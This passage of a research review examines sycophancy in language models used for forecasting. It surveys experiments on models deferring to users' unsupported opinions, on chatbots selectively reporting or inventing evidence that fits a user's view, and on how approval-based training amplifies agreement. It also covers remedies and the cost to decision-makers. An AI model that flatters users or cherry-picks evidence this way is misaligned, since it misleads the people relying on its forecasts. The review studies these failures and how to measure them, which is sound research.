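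The models had three tasks, which were to forecast how a negotiation or an argument would end from part of the transcript, to judge whether an action in a short story was moral, and to judge whether an action would be socially acceptable. In the last task, the evidence was the country where the action took place. In the other two, a GPT model invented the evidence.

The researchers measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because equally strong evidence always produces an equal change on this scale. The table shows how their average changes would affect a 70% forecast.

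| Model | No opinion | Stranger's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 68% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 72% | 73% |

All six models changed their answers more in response to the user's opinion than to the stranger's, but the size of the difference varied a lot. The stranger's opinion alone produced about four fifths of GPT-4o mini's movement and none of the movement in the two Llama models. The effects also changed when the researchers sampled five answers per question instead of taking one without randomness. The user's opinion then moved Mistral about a quarter as far and GPT-4o mini 40% further.

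The comparison depends on the stranger and the user being equally likely to be right, which is a reasonable assumption for a short story that neither of them wrote. But a user who works at the merging firm probably knows more about the merger than a stranger called Emma, so the assistant could be right to update more when the user disagrees with it.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

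Atwell and colleagues also tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked each model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurred and if it didn't, and its posterior. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior the other answers implied.

Suppose a model gives a merger a 70% chance of closing on time. It also estimates that the regulator's staff are twice as likely to finish their review this month if the merger will close on time as if it won't. Together, these estimates imply that the model should move to 82% when it learns that the staff have finished, so an answer of 75% is off by 7 points. This check doesn't require knowing whether the merger closed, so it also works for moral judgments, which have no agreed answer. However, a model with absurd views about regulators can still pass if it is consistent.

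The models were very inconsistent even when the user gave no opinion. The typical gap between their stated and implied posteriors ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 27. Adding the user's opinion changed the typical gap by 6 points or less in every model, so sycophancy was a smaller problem for these models than poor handling of evidence.

The implied posterior leaves out the user's opinion, so this measure treats that opinion as worthless. This is fair when the user has only read the same transcript, but the measure would count giving proper weight to a deal lawyer's opinion as an error.

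### How sycophancy can reduce error

The user's opinion changed the overall error so little partly because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. The model that gives 75% when its own figures imply 82%, for example, is 7 points too low. If the user then says the merger will close and the model moves to 80%, its error falls to 2 points. A model that had updated too far on the evidence, to 90%, might move to 94%, and its error would rise from 8 points to 12.

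In all six models Atwell and colleagues studied, when a model moved toward the user's view, its typical error rose by 3 to 21 points if it had already updated too much on the evidence and fell by 9 to 36 points if it had updated too little. The rise is true by definition, since moving further past the right answer always increases the error. Models that had updated too little could have overshot and increased their error too, so the fall is a real finding.

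Sycophancy isn't a useful correction, though, because a user who believed the merger would fail would have pushed the model's forecast below 75%, further from 82%. But the result means that removing sycophancy from an assistant that updates too little, as the small models in Yuan and colleagues' EvolveCast test seemed to, could make its measured accuracy worse. The developer would have to correct how the assistant responds to evidence at the same time.

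### Recalibration and training for consistency

*BASIL* tested three remedies, including recalibration after the fact. This method used known outcomes to correct the models' priors, then multiplied the odds of each stated posterior by the same factor by which the correction had changed the prior's odds. Correcting only the priors made the models less consistent, but correcting the posteriors as well reduced the error.

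Recalibration can shrink the gap in percentage points between the stated posterior and the implied posterior, but the model still judges the strength of the evidence as badly as before. The method multiplies the odds of both posteriors by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The gap can shrink because that ratio covers fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%. Recalibration also hardly changed the movement toward users. In GPT-4o mini, the total shift was 0.398 in log-odds before recalibration and 0.402 after it.

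The researchers tried the other two remedies, both forms of training, only on the smallest Llama model. In BayesSFT, they trained the model on 600 of its own most consistent posteriors, so that it would give the same posterior whether the user, a stranger or no one had offered an opinion. In BayesDPO, they trained it on pairs of candidate posteriors to prefer the one closer to the figure implied by Bayes' rule. Both methods made the model significantly more consistent.

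| Llama 3.2 1B | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT removed about 90% of the extra shift for the user, but the model then began to shift toward strangers' opinions too, so the total shift fell by only a third. With five sampled answers per question, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77 under BayesSFT, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. A developer who looked only at the extra shift for the user would have thought BayesSFT had nearly solved the problem. BayesSFT also sets the same target regardless of who holds the opinion, which is wrong for an assistant that sometimes talks to people with private information.

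### Sycophancy as overrated evidence

All but one of the models in *BASIL* are small or old. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four frontier models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. The researchers added a sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied who it was attributed to. They used the wrong answer that another model rated most plausible.

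The models' preference for credible outside sources over users came up earlier. Several other results also suggest that the models were weighing claims and not just agreeing with people:

- When the prompt said that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more often as the figure rose.
- When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.
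- An answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and for most models it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely reported what the tool had returned.

Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an ordinary third party, which agrees with *BASIL*.

The researchers then tested whether the models changed their answers to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both conditions. To check that the models could distinguish the conditions, the researchers gave them a separate choice in which the best option depended on whether the user would see the reply. The test may still understate how much models adjust their answers to please users, because the prompts in both conditions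 said that only factual correctness would count.

### Models that resist users also resist good sources

The study's most important result for a developer comes from comparing how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as reliable. For this comparison, the researchers added questions the model had got wrong, which made up half the set, and had the user or source give the right answer.

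| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 adopted 27% of the suggestions. Since only half of the suggestions were correct, it can have accepted at most 54% of the corrections a credible source offered. Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so it must have accepted at least 56% of users' false claims. Neither model distinguished well between a user's bare assertion and a credible source. Opus 5 distinguished less, although it would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone.

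Opus 5 may have been harder for anyone to sway simply because it was surer of its answers. To rule this out, the researchers varied the instructions within a single model, adding prompts that warned against deferring to the user but didn't mention other sources. In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they also adjusted the models' internal activity directly. The changes that most reduced deference to users also tended to most reduce how much the models updated on credible sources, with a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

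Prompts had other drawbacks too. On held-out questions, one warning cut the share of answers Llama changed under user influence from 57% to 22%, but Llama's score on a trivia test fell from 62% to 37%. In Qwen, the same warning reduced the share only from 51% to 48%.

### Removing a thousand weights

The researchers also looked for a shared cause inside the two open models. They estimated which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) most supported sycophantic answers, excluded any that seemed important for ordinary questions, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, or about one in ten million weights. Under user influence, Llama then changed 38% of its answers instead of 57%, and Qwen 29% instead of 51%. Most of the models' general abilities barely changed. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

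However, the models also learned less from good sources, although the researchers had used no examples of such sources to choose the weights. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, its movement toward that answer fell by 53%, while its movement toward a user's wrong answer fell by only 35%. Qwen did better, with falls of 25% for reliable sources and 42% for users' wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the search using examples of reliable sources and no users, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. Deferring to users and learning from reliable sources therefore depend on partly overlapping sets of weights.

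The researchers infer from these results that making a model less sycophantic risks making it worse at learning from what people tell it. There is good evidence of this for the remedies they tried, which were warnings, adjustments to internal activity and the removal of weights, but none of these taught a model which claims to accept.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist wrong answers lost much of their ability to accept right ones, and that training only for acceptance had the reverse effect. Models trained on both had the best overall accuracy. The trade-off may therefore come from training for only one of these skills, rather than from a fixed limit on what a model can learn.

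### The approval account

The more familiar explanation of sycophancy is that it comes from training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. Training then changes the odds that the model agrees with a mistaken user:

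odds after training = odds before × *e*^(*β* × reward advantage of agreeing)

Here *β* is how strongly training favors reward. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. If training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 4, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 50% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 4% of the time. Training therefore increases sycophancy most, in percentage points, where the model already had a substantial chance of either agreeing or disagreeing.

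The researchers took questions on which the user had stated or implied a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger batches increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

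They propose penalising agreement with false claims during training, just enough that the model doesn't agree with them more than it did before. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it. It also requires someone to know which claims are false. With forecasts, a developer could wait for the outcomes and penalise agreement with every user who turned out wrong, but that would also penalise the assistant for trusting a well-informed user who was unlucky.

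### What each account explains

The approval account explains where the habit comes from, and why the models defer more to a user than to a stranger with the same opinion. It doesn't easily explain why a textbook influences them more than the user does, or why hiding the answer from the user makes so little difference. Those results fit better with the idea that the models treat whatever is in the prompt as evidence and often give it too much weight.

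One result in the appendix of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* counts against explaining sycophancy as a response to evidence. Some prompts contained only a wish, such as that the user would be pleased by a particular answer, which is no evidence that the answer is correct. Qwen still changed 74% of its answers after these prompts, compared with 51% after ordinary expressions of belief or doubt. Llama changed about 58% in both cases. The models may have read the wish as an instruction, but even then they were accommodating the user rather than learning from them.

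The two accounts are compatible, because training on approval could teach a model a general habit of accepting what the prompt asserts, even when no user is present. Changing the reward addresses flattery and deference to the user's wishes, but an assistant that gives too much weight to bare assertions also needs practice in judging how well people support their claims.

### A training method that needs no answers

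Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to change the reward without needing to know the right answers. They used the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. The model answers a question 64 times, and each time also predicts how common each answer will be. Answers get a higher reward if they turn out to be more common than predicted. If every response repeats the user's opinion and predicts that the others will too, none gets any reward.

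With the truth serum, a small model went from changing 23% of its answers under user pressure to changing 4% on a set of 100 true-or-false questions, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But for three of the five models tested, the rate of changed answers barely moved. Ordinary training on questions with known answers did slightly better than the truth serum and used about an eightieth of the computation.

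The experiment also shows that this rate can mislead. One training variant produced a model that gave the same answer to every question, so it stopped changing its answers under pressure, but its accuracy was about 50%. The user statements in the test expressed opinions, so even the successful version might have become worse at accepting evidence without the test detecting it.

### What carries over to forecasting

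If a model already knows the answer to a quiz question, it should ignore a user who disagrees. But nobody knows yet whether the merger will close, and the user may have better information than the assistant, so deference that is excessive in a quiz might be right for some forecasts. A model also either adopts a quiz answer or doesn't, whereas it can adjust a forecast by degrees. Sonnet 5's 78% is the share of answers it adopted, which doesn't measure whether a user's opinion would move its merger forecast by 2 points or by 20.

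The conversation task in *BASIL* is closer to forecasting, because the model gives a probability for an event whose outcome it can't look up. But the main results pool this task with the moral and cultural judgments, and two annotators rated only 77% of its invented evidence as high quality. The user also has no information beyond the transcript, so the task can't test how a model treats a user who does.

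According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, training amplifies agreement with users most where a model could plausibly answer either way. Most questions worth forecasting are of this kind, so forecasts may be especially vulnerable. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Shapira and colleagues tested the theory only on factual questions.

Two newer tests measure how much models shift their answers on questions without known answers. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) gave 18 models more than 11,000 prompts about 349 claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. They excluded prompts that contained new evidence. Other models estimated how strongly each prompt and reply supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, so 0 means the user's attitude had no effect.

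Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and GLM-5.2 scored 28. Suppose a model would support a claim at 70% for an undecided user. If the user seemed 90% sure, a model with a score of 28 would support the claim at 81%, while a model with a score of 1 would stay at about 70%. When users gave the models a task that assumed the claim was true, every score rose, to 19 for Fable 5 and 70 for GLM-5.2. By the same calculation, these two models would support the claim at 78% and 92%, respectively. A firm may therefore get a more independent answer by asking for a forecast of whether a merger will close on time than by asking for a memo explaining why it will.

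*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models by requesting probabilities with and without a user who stated a view or had money at stake. It measured how far each model moved toward the user, as a share of the furthest it could have moved. Scores ran from 9%, for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to 35%. A model starting at 70% would go to about 73% if it moved 9% of the way toward certainty, and to about 80% if it moved 35% of the way.

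These results suggest that the best current models change their forecasts only a little in response to an unsupported opinion. Phan and colleagues count all movement toward the user as a failure, which is right when the user has only a financial stake, but a stated view can be evidence. Neither test includes users who supply good evidence, and Botas and colleagues warn that a model too rigid to update on anything could score well on theirs. Fable 5's score of 1 could reflect either excellent judgement or excessive rigidity.

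### Measuring resistance and uptake together

An evaluation has to include claims that should not change the forecast and claims that should change it a lot, and score the same assistant on both. This is easier with yes-or-no forecasts than with quizzes, because a user's stated track record implies an exact answer. Suppose the assistant gives a merger a 70% chance of closing, and a user who has been right on a known share of similar questions says it will close. If the user is equally reliable about events that happen and events that don't, and has evidence independent of the assistant's, the right forecasts are as follows.

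| User's record | Likelihood ratio | Right forecast | Assistant that never moves | Assistant that always triples the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 20% of the time | 1/4 | 37% | 70% | 88% |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Right 90% of the time | 9 | 95% | 70% | 88% |

A test with only 50%-record users would give the stubborn assistant a perfect score, while one with only 90%-record users would favour the assistant that believes everyone, since 88% is much closer to 95% than to the stubborn assistant's forecast. Including all three groups of users shows that neither assistant accounts for how reliable the user is.

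The evaluator can summarise the results with a regression, using paired prompts to measure each movement:

change in log-odds toward the user's position = *c* + *k* × log(likelihood ratio) + error

The constant *c* measures how far the assistant updates on a claim that carries no evidence, and should be 0. The slope *k* measures how much of the real evidence it uses, and should be 1. The stubborn assistant has a value of 0 for both. The assistant that believes everyone also has a *k* of 0, but its *c* is the logarithm of 3.

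Real users rarely come with a track record, so the evaluation should also include the support they do offer, such as a genuine document, a named source or a first-hand account. It should include reasons that only sound like support too, because an assistant that had learned to ignore bare assertions could still be swayed by them. In the pruning study, Qwen changed 38% of its answers when a user pushed back without a reason, and 72% when the user added an empty one, such as a claim that the wording ruled out the other choices.

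To test any remedy for sycophancy, a developer needs to measure *c* and *k* before and after applying it. The remedy has worked if *c* moves toward 0 and *k* doesn't fall. If both fall, as the results for the warning prompts suggest they might, the developer has to decide whether fewer false agreements are worth the lost corrections. That depends on how many users have information the assistant lacks.

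## What wrong deference costs a decision-maker

Giving a user's words too much or too little weight produces a wrong forecast, but the error costs the user money only if it changes a decision, so the same 15-point error can cost a firm a million dollars or nothing.

### A decision with a threshold

The cost-loss model describes the simplest decision of this kind. Meteorologists use it to work out what weather forecasts are worth, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. A firm can pay a cost *C* now to avoid a loss *L* if some event happens, and it pays *C* whether or not the event happens. If the chance of the event is *q*, doing nothing costs *qL* on average, so the firm should pay when

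*q* > *C* / *L*

Suppose the firm will lose $10 million of business if its competitor's merger closes on time, unless it first signs long-term contracts with its main customers. If getting those contracts requires $4 million in discounts, the firm's threshold for offering them is a 40% chance that the merger closes on time.

A wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision only if the forecast and the true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold, *t*. If the true chance is below the threshold and the forecast is above it, the firm pays *C*, which equals *tL*, to avoid an average loss of only *qL*. It wastes (*t* − *q*)*L*. If the true chance is above the threshold and the forecast is below it, the firm saves *tL* but faces an average loss of *qL*, so it is worse off by (*q* − *t*)*L*. In both cases the cost of the mistake, called regret, is

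regret = *L* × the distance from *q* to *t*

The forecast doesn't appear in this formula, so once it is on the wrong side of the threshold, its distance from the threshold doesn't matter.

In the earlier example of a user who reports that the regulator's staff have recommended approval, the right forecast was 45%. An assistant that ignored the user would forecast 30%, and one that believed the user completely would forecast 60%. The table shows what each error costs the firm on average.

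| Cost of the contracts | Threshold | Ignoring the user (30%) | Believing the user fully (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| $3.5 million | 35% | $1 million | $0 |
| $4 million | 40% | $0.5 million | $0 |
| $5 million | 50% | $0 | $0.5 million |
| $5.5 million | 55% | $0 | $1 million |
| $7 million | 70% | $0 | $0 |

If the contracts cost $5 million, a forecast of 60% leads the firm to spend $5 million to avoid an average loss of $4.5 million. If they cost $4 million, a forecast of 30% leads it to save $4 million and face the same average loss. If the contracts cost $2 million or $7 million, all three forecasts lead to the same decision, so neither error costs anything.

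An assistant that knows the threshold can also work out whether a claim is worth checking. In the earlier example, a search for the staff's recommendation had an even chance of moving the forecast to 60% or back to 30%. If the contracts cost $5 million, a firm that doesn't search will not sign them and will lose $4.5 million on average. A firm that searches will pay for the contracts if the forecast rises to 60%, and will face an average loss of $3 million if it falls to 30%. That averages $4 million, so the search is worth $0.5 million. If the contracts cost $2 million, the search is worth nothing, because the firm will sign them whatever the result.

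The model assumes that the contracts prevent the whole loss and that the firm cares only about its average cost. If the contracts would save only part of the business, *L* should be the value of that part. A firm that couldn't survive losing $10 million should sign at a lower probability than the formula gives.

### From thresholds to the Brier score

Often the assistant doesn't know the threshold, and people who see the same forecast may have different ones. Suppose every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Only those between the true chance *q* and the forecast *p* cause a mistake, and averaging the regret over all thresholds gives

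average regret = *L* × (*p* − *q*)² / 2

With a 15-point error, the threshold falls in the gap 15% of the time. When it does, the average cost is $0.75 million, so the overall average is $112,500. That average is the same for forecasts of 30% and 60%. If nobody knows anything about the thresholds, too much deference costs as much as too little when the errors are the same size.

The squared error in this formula is the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster can control. Lowering the Brier score by 0.01 is therefore worth an average of $50,000 per decision with $10 million at stake. The assistant in the earlier example scored 0.18 on its own and 0.24 when it copied its users, so copying would cost them an average of $300,000 per decision.

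Flores and colleagues credit this link between the Brier score and the cost of decisions to Shuford and others (1966). They state it without dividing by 2, but their table of costs implies the division. Sharma's derivation in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) includes it.

Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is a poor substitute for the Brier score, because it measures regret only for people whose threshold for acting is 50%. A firm whose contracts cost $2 million needs to know whether the chance is above 20%, so an assistant that says only whether the merger will probably close doesn't give it enough information. Weather forecasters have the same problem. The European weather centre ECMWF compared a single forecast with an ensemble, which runs a weather model many times to produce probabilities. The ensemble was more valuable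 at every threshold, and the single forecast was no better than historical averages for people with very high or very low thresholds.

### When the average misleads

Real thresholds are not spread evenly. Flores and colleagues discuss a criticism from medicine that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would use. Their solution is a version that averages only over a plausible range. If the firm's precautions always cost between 5% and 20% of the loss they prevent, forecasts of 30% and 60% are harmless when the right figure is 45%, because all three lead to the same decisions, but both forecasts worsen the Brier score.

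For a firm with such cheap precautions, forecasts that are too low are usually more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. Suppose the right forecast is 30%, the contracts cost $1.5 million, and a user who hopes the merger fails persuades the assistant to lower its forecast to 10%. The firm doesn't sign the contracts, which leaves it $1.5 million worse off on average than if it had.

A forecast can also be closer to the truth and still lead to a worse decision. If the right forecast is 45% and the decision threshold is 50%, a forecast of 52% leads to a mistake and one of 25% doesn't. *Probability Contracts* (2026) found this with language models. Averaging two of a model's probabilities for the same case gives a better expected Brier score than picking one at random, but it increased the average loss in 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost. Better forecasts don't guarantee better business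 results either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

### Losing a second opinion

Users who hear their own number repeated may mistake it for an independent forecast. If half of all comparable mergers close on time, a user who starts at 70% and makes this mistake will move to about 84%. Suppose the user can sign contracts for $8 million to avoid a loss that would average $7 million at 70%. At 84%, the average loss appears to be about $8.4 million, so the user will sign. If 70% was right, signing wastes $1 million on average.

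The user also loses any disagreement the assistant would have expressed. Suppose the assistant's own research, independent of the user's, supported 40%. Combining the two forecasts would have given odds of 14 to 9, or 61%. Averaged over all thresholds, being at 84% instead of 61% costs about $280,000. A user who realised that the assistant was only repeating the number would stay at 70%, at a cost of about $42,000, so most of the loss in this example comes from mistaking repetition for confirmation.

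Double-counting can also lead to a bad decision when the assistant has given the user's information the right weight. If the user doesn't realise that the 45% in the earlier example already includes their report about the regulator's staff, and adjusts for it again, they will arrive at 61%. That is above the 50% threshold, so the harm is the same as if the assistant had believed them completely. The assistant can reduce this risk by saying, "My 45% already takes your report into account."

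### How radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own

The move to 84% assumes that people multiply odds when they hear a second opinion, which they may not do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the case, also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five specialists as the right answer.

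The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information the AI lacked.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log-odds without the AI

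Someone who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement would have a *b* and a *d* of 1, as long as the likelihood ratio counted only what the prediction added to what they already knew. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.87, so they gave the AI's prediction far too little weight. In the best-fitting version of the model, they also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgement, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

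These errors partly offset each other when the two opinions agree. By this formula, a user who behaved like the radiologists would go from 70% to only about 72% after the assistant repeated their number. But people who give the AI too little weight can still move in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist looking at an X-ray puts the chance at 60%, and the AI says 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent would see it as further evidence of the condition, because 30% is above the base rate. But the AI based its lower estimate on the same image, so the radiologist should probably lower the 60%.

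In about a fifth of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent implied an adjustment in the wrong direction. In these cases, seeing the prediction increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. Predictions helped most when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. This may not apply to a forecasting assistant. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier that couldn't read the clinical history or explain its predictions, whereas a user can tell a forecasting assistant what they know. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians improved when they worked with an AI that could discuss the case. But a user who has read the same press coverage as the assistant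 can easily make the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

### Trials of forecasting assistants

An early experiment suggested that even a bad assistant could help people forecast. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities, such as the dollar's value in roubles at the end of the year (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that refused to give forecasts.

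People using the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's. The error was 28% lower for people using the deliberately noisy assistant, though the difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. The noisy assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked both assistants to forecast how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, the good assistant's answer was 20% too high and the noisy one's was 471% too high.

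One question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network explains much of this surprise. Many people guessed far too low, and users of the noisy assistant did better because it led them to enter much higher numbers. Excluding that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is less reliable than the main result.

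The noisy assistant still helped after this correction, but it isn't clear why. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may itself improve people's thinking. The experiment can't confirm this, because the control group's model was weaker and unwilling to forecast, and no group worked without an AI. The experiment also doesn't show that a sycophantic assistant would help, because the noisy assistant made its own mistakes rather than repeating the user's.

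Newer evidence is limited. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a trial with 78 people in 26 teams, where 14 teams could use one of four language models. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others worked through the question with it. Those who use a model to check a guess are the most likely to mistake a repetition of their own view for independent confirmation. But participants chose how to use the model, so differences in accuracy between these groups may only reflect who was in them.

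### Models of repeated agreement

Mistaking agreement for confirmation does more damage when it happens repeatedly. If the user who went from 70% to 84% reports the new figure, hears the assistant repeat it, and again treats the agreement as independent evidence, they will reach 97%.

A careful user wouldn't treat a bare repetition as new evidence, but an assistant can also agree by choosing which facts to mention. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this with a user who follows Bayes' rule. The user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. In each round:

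1. The user states an opinion, choosing "yes" or "no" at random in proportion to their current belief.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, and makes something up if necessary.
4. The user updates on the report.

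The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the wrong answer. A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial gives each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and so reaches 99% confidence after only 12 more reports for the wrong answer than against it.

With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became convinced of the wrong answer. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, this happened in half of the conversations, because users became convinced of whichever answer they favoured early on. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds significantly increased the rate.

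Making the chatbot truthful reduced but didn't eliminate the problem. A truthful chatbot could still choose evidence that suited the user, who would assume it had been chosen at random. An assistant does the same if it finds two true stories about the merger, one about a supportive regulator and one about a nervous lender, and mentions only the one that fits the user's view.

Warning the user also helped. An informed user, who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies, was misled much less often. A moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled informed users more often than an impartial one did, but the rate fell when sycophancy was frequent enough to detect easily. True but selectively chosen statements misled informed users more than invented ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

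The risk to informed users is small, though. If a user starts at 50% and knows how common each degree of sycophancy is, Bayes' rule limits the chance of ever becoming 99% confident of a falsehood to about 1 in 99. The much higher rates occur only when the user wrongly trusts the chatbot. The simulated user also has no other source of information, while someone following a merger can read the news.

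Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, similarly assume that a user forms a hypothesis and tells it to a chatbot, which supplies examples that would be likely if the hypothesis were true. The user treats these examples as independent evidence. The average probability that users assign to each hypothesis stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth, but each user grows more confident in the hypothesis they started with.

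In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they gave a guess and their confidence in it, then saw another example from a chatbot. If someone guessed that the numbers rose by 2, 8-10-12 would fit the guess, while 2-8-14 would contradict it but still follow the real rule.

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
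|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses, although all its examples could be true. The comparison with random numbers was exploratory, and more people in the random-number group failed to finish. A number puzzle also differs greatly from a merger decision, where the user may have good reasons for their opinion and can ask for evidence against it.

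### A larger experiment found less harm

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investments, forecasts and updates on evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes, while others decided without a chat.

The chatbots were sycophantic: on average, 62% of the considerations they raised supported the person's initial leaning. But talking to them brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect beforehand, 82% expected people to move further apart. An even more sycophantic version reduced the convergence, but didn't push people further apart than if they hadn't chatted.

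Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful facts from the chatbots and made some allowance for flattery, as the informed user does in Chandra and colleagues' model. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation. The chats averaged about nine messages, so the experiment can't show what happens after a hundred rounds, but it does suggest that a short conversation with a mildly sycophantic assistant can be better than none.

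### Would users abandon an assistant that ignored them?

Users may stop consulting an assistant that gives too little weight to the information they supply. If a user shares a genuine letter from the regulator and the forecast stays at 30%, the user may reasonably conclude that the assistant can't use what they know.

This could justify a little too much deference. Suppose users score 0.24 on their own and 0.18 with an accurate assistant, so abandoning it costs $300,000 per $10 million decision. A slightly more agreeable assistant that scores 0.19 costs $50,000 more per decision than the accurate one. If nobody abandons the agreeable assistant, users do better with it overall when more than one in six would abandon the accurate one. This trade-off arises only when users want their information to get more weight than it should. It doesn't arise with the letter, because giving the letter proper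 weight both improves the forecast and keeps the user.

The evidence on what users want is mixed. Batista and Griffiths describe two 2025 studies in which people trusted sycophantic chatbots more, or rated their answers more highly and were more willing to use them again. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly agreeable, so people may like agreement only up to a point.

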